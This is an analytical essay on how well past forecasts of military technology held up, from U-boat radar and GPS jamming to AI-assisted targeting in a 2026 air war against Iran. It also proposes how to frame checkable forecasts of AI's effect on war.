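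The simulations of 73 Easting suggest that the opponent matters a great deal. In them, a better-equipped or more competent enemy could destroy most of the American force. Biddle thought that armies as unskilled as Iraq's were probably more common than some people assumed, but not common enough for 1991 to serve as a model of future wars. Planners who judged future wars by the Gulf War could therefore send too small a force against a skilled enemy, or a needlessly large one against an unskilled enemy.

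Countermeasures are easier to study than differences in skill, because a weapon's effect can rise and fall several times within one war.

### Radar in the Bay of Biscay

German U-boats based in occupied France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic. They ran on batteries underwater and had to surface to recharge them, so Allied aircraft patrolled the bay. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) reconstructs this contest from Allied flying records and the war diary of Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats.

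By the end of 1941, U-boat crews had learned to surface only at night. Aircraft could find the U-boats by radar but lost contact in the last mile or so of the approach. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh developed a searchlight for those last moments, and from about June 1942 aircraft used it with radar to hunt at night. Many U-boat crews responded by surfacing in daylight, when aircrews could see them. There were nearly 40 daylight sightings in September 1942, according to a 1945 British account on the Signals Museum website.

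The Germans then fitted U-boats with a receiver called Metox, which picked up the radar's signal. When the distance doubles, the signal reaching a U-boat falls to a quarter of its strength, while the echo reaching the aircraft falls to a sixteenth because it also weakens on the way back. A U-boat with a receiver can therefore usually detect the radar before the radar detects the U-boat. McCue estimates that in practice the radar worked at about 8 kilometres and Metox at about 24. An aircraft took more than three minutes to fly the roughly 16 kilometres between those ranges, which gave the U-boat time to dive.

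In early 1943 the Allies introduced a radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres instead of 1.5 metres, and Metox could not receive the shorter wavelength. The Luftwaffe recovered one of the new radars from a crashed aircraft almost at once, but the Germans took about six months to connect it with their U-boat losses. They first suspected infrared detectors, and then Metox itself, after a British prisoner told them that aircraft were homing in on its emissions. In August Dönitz told his crews to stop using Metox. By then he had also ordered them to stay under water as much as possible.

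The table groups McCue's monthly figures into four periods. Patrols sight more U-boats when more are in the bay, so the last column divides the sighting rate by the average number there.

| Period | Main change | Sightings | Flying hours | Sightings per 1,000 hours | The same, per U-boat present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 1942 | Night patrols with radar and searchlights | 122 | 13,650 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
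| October 1942–January 1943 | Metox in wide use | 61 | 15,230 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| February–July 1943 | 10-centimetre radar | 365 | 33,150 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| August–December 1943 | U-boats stay submerged; better receiver from October | 62 | 34,000 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Not all of this was due to the devices. Short winter days probably explain part of the first fall. McCue adjusted the figures for the season and found that large swings remained, most of which followed changes in equipment and tactics. The second fall began in August, too early for short days to explain it and two months before the Germans had a receiver that worked against the new radar, so most of it must have come from U-boats staying submerged. McCue likewise finds that this tactic did more for the U-boats than any of their devices.

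He also estimates that the average innovation lost its effect within two months. That figure is based on 25 months of data and only a few innovations, so it is very rough.

The patrols continued to hinder U-boats even when they found few of them, because U-boats that submerged to avoid them travelled slowly. Dönitz's records imply that the average crossing took about 61 hours in the summer of 1942 and 111 hours in the last five months of 1943. A return trip therefore took about four days longer, leaving each U-boat less time to attack convoys. A simple count would miss this effect, as it would in the case of the 1991 hunt for Scud launchers.

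The patrols also sank 44 U-boats between January 1942 and January 1944. McCue estimates that each sinking took about 78,000 hours of work, including aircraft maintenance but not construction. The Germans needed between 250,000 and 800,000 hours to build a U-boat.

McCue uses the case to criticize two opposite mistakes. One is what the physicist Herbert York called "the fallacy of the last move", the assumption that the enemy will not respond to a new weapon. The other is rejecting a weapon because the enemy will eventually respond, even though a series of temporary advantages can be very valuable. McCue's argument is right for deciding what to build, but temporary advantages are hard to forecast. Aircraft made 18.3 sightings per 1,000 hours in May 1943, and anyone who expected that rate to continue would have predicted about ten times too many sightings for August through December.

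### Anti-tank missiles in 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Israeli-occupied Sinai. Israeli tanks counterattacked with little infantry or artillery support, and Egyptian infantry destroyed many of them with rocket launchers and Soviet-made Sagger missiles. Commentators in several countries declared the tank obsolete.

An obvious weakness of the Sagger was that its operator had to steer it with a small joystick, through a wire, for up to about 25 seconds. Within days Israeli crews had learned to watch for launches, drive for cover and fire at the launch point. Commanders also brought up more artillery and infantry. On 14 October Egypt lost more than 200 tanks when they attacked in the open, beyond most of their own missile cover. Israeli tanks soon began crossing the canal westward.

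Later studies generally attributed only a minority of Israel's tank losses to missiles. In the following years designers developed new kinds of armour against the missiles' warheads, and missile makers responded with double warheads. Tanks played a large part in the 1991 war.

So the forecast was wrong for at least the next few decades, though the missile did have a lasting effect. Armies became much more reluctant to send tanks forward without infantry and artillery. The Israelis had made the opposite mistake before the war. After their victories of 1967, they expected tanks to manage largely alone and underestimated what infantry with missiles could do.

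### Guided shells under jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a target using signals from GPS satellites. In 2014 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, put its reliability at 97 per cent and its accuracy at under 10 metres. (Reliability is the share of shells that function properly, which is not the same as the share that hit.)

Ukraine's experience was different. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post reported on in May 2024, more than half of the Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but Russian jamming of GPS reduced the share to below 10 per cent over the next several months. Ukraine stopped using the shells, and the United States stopped sending them.

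The size of the fall is uncertain because Ukrainian gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months, and nobody observed where many of them landed. The officials who discussed the assessments also had a reason to stress failures, since they wanted to draw attention to what Ukraine needed. Jamming may not explain the whole fall, because some Western shells that did not use GPS also became less effective, for unknown reasons. But a fall from over 50 to under 10 per cent is large enough that jamming very probably caused much of it.

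JDAM guided bombs went through a faster cycle. According to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, American forces came out of Desert Storm wanting a precision bomb that would work in any weather. GPS made that possible, but it also made the bomb dependent on a faint radio signal. Ukraine began using JDAMs in February 2023, and within weeks jamming was making some miss by between 20 metres and more than a kilometre. The manufacturers supplied an improved version in May, but the Russians stepped up their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July. It still stayed above 60 per cent for much of the year.

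Another American bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target almost 90 per cent of the time. Ukraine had received it only in November 2023, a few months before the last assessment. The Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become much less effective within a year.

Jammers also cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. In 2024 Russian units began to use drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them and communicate through it, so there is no radio link to jam. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. Troops on both sides now hang nets over roads and carry shotguns to stop such drones. Russian units also came to depend on the fibre, which then rose in price.

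### Casualty forecasts before the 1991 war

Forecasters can be wrong about a war even when they know which armies will fight and what weapons they have. Before Desert Storm, many leading scholars and defence analysts forecast the coalition's casualties. According to Biddle, every published forecast was too high, the best by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by a factor of more than ten. Some official projections were reportedly too high by a factor of more than 200.

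These forecasters underestimated what the coalition's technology and skill could do together. Biddle thinks standard methods fail because they count troops and weapons but largely ignore how well each side will use them. All the errors were in the same direction, so averaging the forecasts would not have removed them. The forecasters probably relied on similar methods and similar past wars. Many may also have thought it worse to predict too few deaths than too many.

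### The revolution in military affairs

The surprising Gulf War victory of 1991 led many people to expect more like it. They spoke of a revolution in military affairs, in which sensors, networks and precision weapons were transforming war. According to Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, they expected long-range strikes to dominate, ground forces to become mostly scouts, and the struggle for information to replace the armoured breakthrough. Admiral Bill Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that new technology made American victory "inevitable and our historically small loss of life probable".

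The argument was also about money. Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia*, a sceptical article from the time, says advocates wanted to spend more on preparing for an uncertain future and less on overseas engagement and readiness for nearer threats.

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq seemed to prove the advocates right. In Afghanistan in 2001, small American teams worked with local fighters and called in satellite-guided bombs, and the Taliban government soon collapsed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq needed a large ground force, contrary to the forecast, but Malkasian puts American losses at only one in 2,500.

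Insurgencies followed in both Iraq and Afghanistan. About 140 American troops died in Iraq before President Bush declared major combat over on 1 May 2003, and more than 4,000 died afterwards. In Afghanistan the Taliban returned to power in 2021. The advocates had been largely right about how quickly American forces could defeat a weak conventional army. They said little about what would happen next, but many people took their forecast to cover the whole war.

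Some people did foresee the problem. In 1998 the British historian Lawrence Freedman warned that weaker opponents would avoid a decisive battle, play for time, inflict pain and draw civilians into the fighting. Another warning came from Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002 meant to test the new ideas. The retired general playing the enemy sent orders by motorcycle courier, so the Americans could not intercept them, and sank much of the American fleet in the simulation. The organizers then restored the ships and continued the exercise.

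American forces kept using precision strikes heavily against terrorist leaders, and later against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Only a few thousand American troops took part in the campaign against the Islamic State, but Iraqi and Kurdish soldiers had to do a lot of hard ground fighting. Meanwhile, Russia and China had studied the 1991 war and built air defences and long-range missiles. Malkasian reports that these are generally judged good enough to stop an air campaign like the one in that war.

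Advocates could reply that the revolution was not finished. *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, took this view after a decade of American successes. The forecast may have been right, but it could not be shown to be wrong because it gave no date.

### A forecaster grades himself

In a book published in 2000, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution predicted how far 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant that performance would improve by at most a few tens of per cent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that the technology would do important things that had been impossible before. He regraded all 29 in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018).

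| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Same grade in 2018 | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | – | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | – |

O'Hanlon concludes that his cautious view has generally held up. For instance, he had doubted that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, because no light or radio wave travels more than about 200 metres through water. In a companion paper, he adds that none of the technologies except computers and robotics underwent a revolution.

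O'Hanlon graded 19 of his 29 forecasts as right. Forecasting "moderate" every time would have got 24 right, but would have missed computer hardware, computer software and robotics, the three technologies that changed most. Of those three, O'Hanlon missed only robotics. A count of correct forecasts is therefore a poor measure, because it gives jet fuel the same weight as computers.

His worst errors were underestimates. He expected high but not revolutionary progress in robotics, because he had examined technologies one at a time and had not foreseen what small, cheap computers would do in aircraft. The wars after 2001 also gave armed forces urgent reasons to develop drones. And he underestimated how vulnerable computers would make the armed forces that relied on them. He now thinks this may have been the most important change of the period, but the grades omit it because it was not one of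 his 29 categories.

Even the 2018 paper may have underestimated drones. It describes their uses as important but niche. Eight years later, drones may well be causing most of the casualties in Ukraine.

### Forecasting devices and forecasting effects

Kott and Perconti (2018) ran a broader test in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including O'Hanlon's book and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with partial credit allowed. At least four scientists assessed each forecast. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

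A forecast counted as entirely true if the device existed in any technologically developed country, whether as a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. One forecast was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, which some Soviet tanks could already do in the 1980s. Kott and Perconti also removed statements that were too vague to judge. They mention a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 per cent of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. That study required the predicted date to be roughly right, so a device forecast for 20 years ahead had to appear within six years of that date. Kott and Perconti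 accepted a device that appeared at any time up to 2020.

They also did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a profound limitation. An army that fails to foresee an enemy's new weapon may suffer more than an army that waits for a device that never arrives.

Kott and Perconti left out the effects of the devices because nobody can observe those without a large war. Effects are much harder to forecast because more things have to go as expected. Suppose a device has a 76 per cent chance of existing by a given date. If it exists, there is a 60 per cent chance that the army will have enough of them and know how to use them. If so, there is a 50 per cent chance that the enemy will have no good countermeasure. The chance that all three happen is 0.76 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 23 per cent, and even then the device may not change who wins.

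Three of the five works predicted swarms of armed drones that could destroy large numbers of ground targets. Someone certain of this in 1997 still could not have inferred that Azerbaijan would win a war in 44 days, or that years of fighting in Ukraine would leave both armies struggling to advance. They would also have needed to know what air defences the Armenians would have in the first war, and that Russia and Ukraine would both build drones by the million in the second.

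## What can be forecast about AI in war

Forecasting the effect of artificial intelligence on war requires predicting how armies and their enemies will use it, as well as what it will be able to do. The largest test so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, in which American forces used AI software to help choose targets at a very high rate. Nearly nine months later, O'Connor (2026) found no conclusive victory in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz.

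### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The main software was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to try to find objects in drone video. According to Lawfare, special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, and even after improvements its detections were wrong more than half the time.

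CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington research centre, describes how the current version works:

1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels.
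3. For a chosen target, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. An officer picks one and orders the strike.
5. Drones or satellites film the result, and staff follow it on the same screen.

A large language model lets staff query all this data in ordinary language and helps them set priorities. In the opening weeks of the war, that model was Anthropic's Claude. Staff officers used to do much of this work by copying information between eight or nine separate systems. Maven speeds up their work, but someone else has to decide what the bombing should achieve.

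### How unusual the target counts were

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. These numbers mean little without a baseline, and the published baselines differ. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

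The tenfold figure is hard to believe. The U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003) reports nearly 1,000 strike sorties on 21 March 2003. If 1,000 targets was ten times the old maximum, those sorties hit at most about 100 targets, or one for every ten sorties, even though they used only precision munitions.

Overall, the 2003 campaign in Iraq struck about twice as many targets a day as the 2026 campaign against Iran. Air Force Magazine (2003) counted 19,898 targets struck in Iraq in about a month, or roughly 660 a day, while the 2026 campaign averaged about 340. But 15,592 of the Iraqi targets were in the fighting around the ground troops or in zones where pilots looked for targets themselves, and the campaign against Iran had no ground invasion to support. Without those targets, the 2003 rate falls to about 140 a day, less than half the 2026 rate. The two totals may also use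 different units, since one building can contain several aiming points.

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, compares more recent wars in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). It found that in the first days of the Iran campaign, the United States and Israel together hit more targets a day than anyone had in any other campaign of recent decades, and about twice as many as Israel hit at the start of its war in Gaza. The closest, according to WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*, was the 1,600 targets Israel claimed to have hit in Lebanon in 24 hours in 2024. Israel had used AI to recommend targets for years by then, so neither comparison shows what an air force can do without AI.

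The first day is a poor measure of AI because much of the target list existed before the war. Park reports in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the pace fell to 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original list was also running out, and staff needed time to find and check new targets.

Targets that appeared during the fighting are better evidence. LatestLY reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were of this kind. In 2003 the Air Force recorded 686 "dynamic" targets and 156 "time-sensitive" ones, so the 2026 figure is nearly five times the 2003 total. AI may well account for some of the increase. But American forces also had far more drones watching the ground than in 2003, and the 2003 total leaves out targets that pilots found themselves.

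By the end of the campaign, finding targets was probably no longer the main limit. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven which says the programme has raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. That is about 15 times the number American forces struck on an average day. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that a fifth of the designated targets were still standing. If the 13,000 targets struck were the other four-fifths, more than 3,000 were left. Even faster software would have added targets to a list that American forces were already not finishing.

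Axios is also the source of a widely repeated remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, that the targets "had been mostly exhausted" by July. O'Connor applies it to Iran as a whole, but in the original report it concerned two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz that month, after a ceasefire had broken down. Cooper thought those strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, and saw no point in continuing unless the United States went back to the unfinished fifth. President Trump paused the strikes partly on Cooper's advice. The forces were also short of interceptor missiles, and Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) reports that Omani officials were travelling to Tehran for talks.

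### Four verdicts on one war

CENTCOM's assessment is the most favourable. Cooper said that American forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. His claim is about a campaign, and he did not specify how much degradation would count as success. If Iran had lost half its missiles and still closed the strait, both CENTCOM and its critics could say they had been right. CENTCOM was also assessing its own performance.

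The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, makes a narrower claim about speed. She cites the general in charge of Air Force special operations, who said that AI had cut the time to get a threat warning into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 260 kilometres in 20 minutes, so many of the old warnings must have arrived after the danger had passed. The general had reason to praise a tool his own command uses, but the argument that faster warnings protect aircraft is convincing. The paper doesn't estimate how many aircraft they saved.

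John Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. He argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself, from Korea and Vietnam onwards, and that the attacks on Iran, Gaza and Lebanon prove AI won't change this. The history is a strong reason to expect little from any bombing campaign, but a weaker reason to conclude that AI adds nothing.

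Suppose bombing alone achieves its political aim one time in ten without AI. One theory is that AI makes no difference, and another is that it doubles the chance to two in ten. An analyst who starts by thinking the theories equally likely, and then sees one AI-assisted campaign fail, should still give the second theory a 47 per cent chance. A success would have raised it to 67 per cent. Neither result would show with much confidence which theory is right, because even a very useful tool would usually fail at a task this hard.

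O'Connor's headline attributes the failure to AI, but the article itself is more qualified. Former officials told him that the systems had largely performed as programmed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, blamed leaders who had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The headline is right only if the war would have gone better without AI. That could be true if confidence in the software led leaders to start a war they would otherwise have avoided. Evidence for that would have to come from records of their discussions before 28 February, similar to the Politburo notes on Afghanistan, and those records are still secret.

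On the first day, strikes planned with Maven's help killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The killing closely matched the Gulf War Air Power Survey's hypothetical bombing of Saddam Hussein. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and Iran went on fighting.

The software's effect is even harder to judge because AI was only one part of the air power used against Iran, and Iran was under other pressures too. Just Security points out that a naval blockade, sanctions and diplomacy were at work alongside the bombing, and warns against crediting or blaming air power alone.

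### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200, most of them children. By late November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, though officials had told reporters that the United States was responsible. People have offered three explanations and often treat them as competing.

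The first explanation is old data. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a preliminary CENTCOM finding that American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. With a correct map, nobody would have had a reason to attack it, so this explanation easily passes the but-for test. Such errors also happen without AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because maps and databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

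Arquilla attributes the strike on the school to haste. He divides a day by about 500 targets and gets just under three minutes for each. But this assumes staff considered the targets one at a time. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had more than two hours for each. The school was also hit on the first day, when forces were working largely from a list prepared in advance. Someone may therefore have approved the target weeks earlier with plenty of time, though haste might still explain why nobody checked it again.

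The third explanation is that people relied too much on the software. Klare says the school was on an AI-generated list that nobody had supervised adequately. He also cites officials who told *The New York Times* that the error was human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also attributes the error to faulty data and careless checking, and says cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm probably made things worse. It says AI tools almost certainly handled the target at some stage.

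Officials who blame human error are protecting a programme they want to expand, and some of those who blame AI opposed the programme before the war. Both explanations can be true. Updating the map or checking it against a recent photograph might have been enough to save the school, so there is no correct percentage of the blame to assign to the software.

What would have replaced the software also matters. Without Maven, analysts might have checked more carefully, or they might have used the same map. A better version of the program might have detected that the building no longer looked like a barracks. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. An inquiry could settle much of this by publishing when the target entered the list, who reviewed it, for how long, and which images they saw.

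To tell whether AI makes bombing more or less dangerous for civilians, analysts need the error rate per target in campaigns with and without it, not the result of a single strike. If AI leaves that rate unchanged but doubles the number of targets struck each day, it also doubles the number of daily mistakes.

### Claims that come with numbers

The best-known figure for staff saved by AI comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Even if this is off by a factor of five, the saving is very large. But no real enemy was jamming the data links or bombing the headquarters during the exercises, and much besides AI improved in those 20 years, including computer networks and the number of drones. The CSIS article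 also relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which sells Maven.

Tech Brew then applied the exercise figure to the war, writing that AI "apparently" cut the team needed in Iran to about 20. No published count of targeting staff in the war supports that.

The Pentagon's own figures are imprecise. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". One page later, he says that the time to synchronize targeting fell "from weeks to hours". These may be different tasks, but he defines neither, and he was explaining why the investments had to be large.

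In June, Stanley swore in a court statement that another AI model, Grok, had "enabled" American forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The government was using the statement to defend a data centre belonging to Grok's maker, xAI, against a pollution lawsuit, according to *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026). CSIS names only Claude as the language model inside Maven. Both models may have helped, because "enabled" means only that a system was useful at some point, and Maven and the aerial tankers could also have enabled the same strikes.

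In Ukraine, the clearest use of AI is in the last part of a drone's flight. The operator picks a target, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it if jamming cuts the radio link. Arquilla considers this far more important than AI-assisted bombing of Iran, but gives no hit rates. In a 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

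Numbers like these come mostly from the people who build and fly the drones, and it's often unclear what they are percentages of. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough for the software to take over, and 30 of those hit. An engineer can truthfully report a hit rate of 75 per cent, but the rate per launch is 30 per cent. That would still be double the old rate of about 15 per cent. The comparison should also include fibre-optic drones, which jamming can't affect either. If the unit would otherwise have used those, the guidance software added much less.

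### AI as one more tool

The cautious view is that AI, like earlier technologies, will help armies roughly in proportion to how well they use it. Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer, writes in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that digital systems are "only as good as the organizations that use them".

Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay made the argument most fully in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a way to make predictions more easily, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. Predictions require good data and someone to judge what to do with them, so data and judgment become more valuable as predictions become easier to make. AI should therefore do best at tasks with plenty of data and clear aims, such as supply, and worst where the enemy is hiding and people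 disagree about the goal.

The Iran war fits this theory well. The software did its part quickly, the worst known mistake involved bad data, and the failure was in judging what the strikes would achieve. But people noticed the fit after the war had begun, and the theory can explain almost any result if analysts decide whether an AI-equipped army had good institutions after seeing whether it won. To test the theory, they have to rate the institutions before they know the result.

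RAND's *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025) makes the question easier to test by dividing it into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. AI could favour finding in one war and hiding in the next, so its average effect across both wars would not help analysts forecast either one.

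Institutions can also be slow. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. They think competition depends more on how widely an army uses a capability than on who has the most advanced version first.

### AI that supplies the skill

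The opposing argument is that AI differs from earlier weapons in exactly the respect that made those weapons disappoint. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier weapons did much less for badly trained armies because the weapon could not supply the skill to use it.
2. Skill was scarce because people needed years to acquire it.
3. AI may soon plan operations, analyse intelligence and fly aircraft as well as good officers do.
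4. An army can copy software in minutes.
5. So a badly trained army could acquire skill about as easily as it acquires equipment, and the old pattern would break.

An AI adviser on a phone could have told the Iraqis at 73 Easting how to dig in their tanks and arrange for warning of an attack. In Biddle's simulation, correcting those two mistakes made American losses much heavier. If AI gave unskilled armies this kind of help, it would narrow the gap between them and skilled ones, whereas Biddle argued that new technology widens it.

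The third step depends on how fast AI improves. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Earlier, even the contributor with the shortest forecast had given only even odds that AI would be able to replace the best researchers before 2029. Such a large change shows how uncertain these dates are, but nobody planning an army for the 2030s can assume that human officers will still plan better than AI.

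Evidence from military tasks is thinner. In August 2020 an AI program won all five simulated dogfights against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school. Arquilla also describes a 2019 war game in which a small force that used AI to manage its reconnaissance beat a much larger one. Dogfights suit AI because computers can simulate them accurately, which lets a program practise millions of times. No simulation of a campaign is nearly as accurate, since even 40 minutes of fighting at 73 Easting proved hard to model, and real campaigns are too rare to practise on. An AI that is much better than people at reasoning from limited evidence might need less practice, but nobody has yet shown this for war.

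Good planning also depends on having the right goals. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. Models playing a game may behave differently from models advising a government, so the result is weak evidence of how likely such a war is. But it suggests that a commander could get very competent advice that serves a goal he does not share.

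The fifth step is the weakest. Soldiers would still have to dig the ramps and stay at their posts during the bombing, at least until robots can do it. Commanders might also ignore an AI system's warnings, as the French ignored the signs of the Ardennes attack in 1940. Rulers who keep their officers weak for fear of a coup might welcome an AI adviser because it cannot lead one, or they might trust it even less than they trust their officers.

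If both sides can buy similar software, AI could transform how armies fight but have little effect on who wins, as rifles and railways did in 1914. The advantage would then go to the side with more drones, better data or larger factories. Getting better models even a few months before the other side would also matter a great deal, because a war can end in that time.

The two views lead to opposite predictions about which armies gain most from AI. If AI is one more tool, it might raise a well-trained army's chance of winning a battle by 25 percentage points and a poorly trained army's by five. If it supplies skill, the gains might be reversed. The exercises with Maven can't show which view is right, because the 18th Airborne Corps is among the best-trained formations in the world and no one has published a similar trial with a poorly trained one. The historical record favours the first view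 for the systems of 2026, but it is a much weaker guide to systems that outperform experts at planning, because no earlier weapon could do that.

### The form of a usable forecast

President Trump said on 1 March 2026 that the war would last "four to five weeks" at most (Boot, 2026). This is better than most forecasts about war because it gives a length of time. It was nearly right about the main bombing campaign, which lasted about 38 days, or five and a half weeks. But Trump spoke of the war, and about that he was badly wrong, since the fighting had resumed by July and had not ended by late November. A defender could still claim afterwards that he meant the campaign.

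A forecast that others can check has to settle five things in advance:

- **Level of outcome:** which level the forecast concerns, and what exactly people will count.
- **Opponent:** who the enemy is, or what kind of enemy, including its air defences and its own AI.
- **Conditions:** what must hold for the forecast to apply, such as the presence of ground troops or working satellite links.
- **Range:** a probability, or an interval with a stated confidence.
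- **Date:** when people can declare it right or wrong.

"AI will dominate the next air war" settles none of these. A usable version might be: "If the United States begins an air campaign of at least 30 days before the end of 2029, against a state without a modern air force and with no ground invasion, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will report striking an average of between 100 and 900 targets a day." The range includes both the narrow rate of 2003 and the 340 a day of 2026, and leaves room for better software and more drones. It is wide because there are only two reasonably similar campaigns to draw on, and because aircraft and munitions, as well as targeting, limit the rate.

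For the war as a whole, the same forecaster might give a 5 to 35 per cent chance that such a campaign makes the enemy accept the main American demand within six months. Among the cases Arquilla discusses, Serbia in 1999 comes closest to a success, and diplomacy also helped there. Better targeting would justify a higher estimate within that range, but not one far above it, unless there is reason to think earlier campaigns failed because they hit too few targets.

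Forecasting AI's effect on the results of wars requires comparing results with and without it, and wars rarely provide that comparison. Armies could produce it themselves by pairing brigade staffs of similar quality in simulated battles, deciding by lot which staff in each pair gets the AI planning software, and recording who wins. If staffs with the software win 65 per cent of matches on average, an army would need about 85 matches for a four-in-five chance of distinguishing this from luck. Running one series with experienced staffs and another with novices would also show which group gains more.
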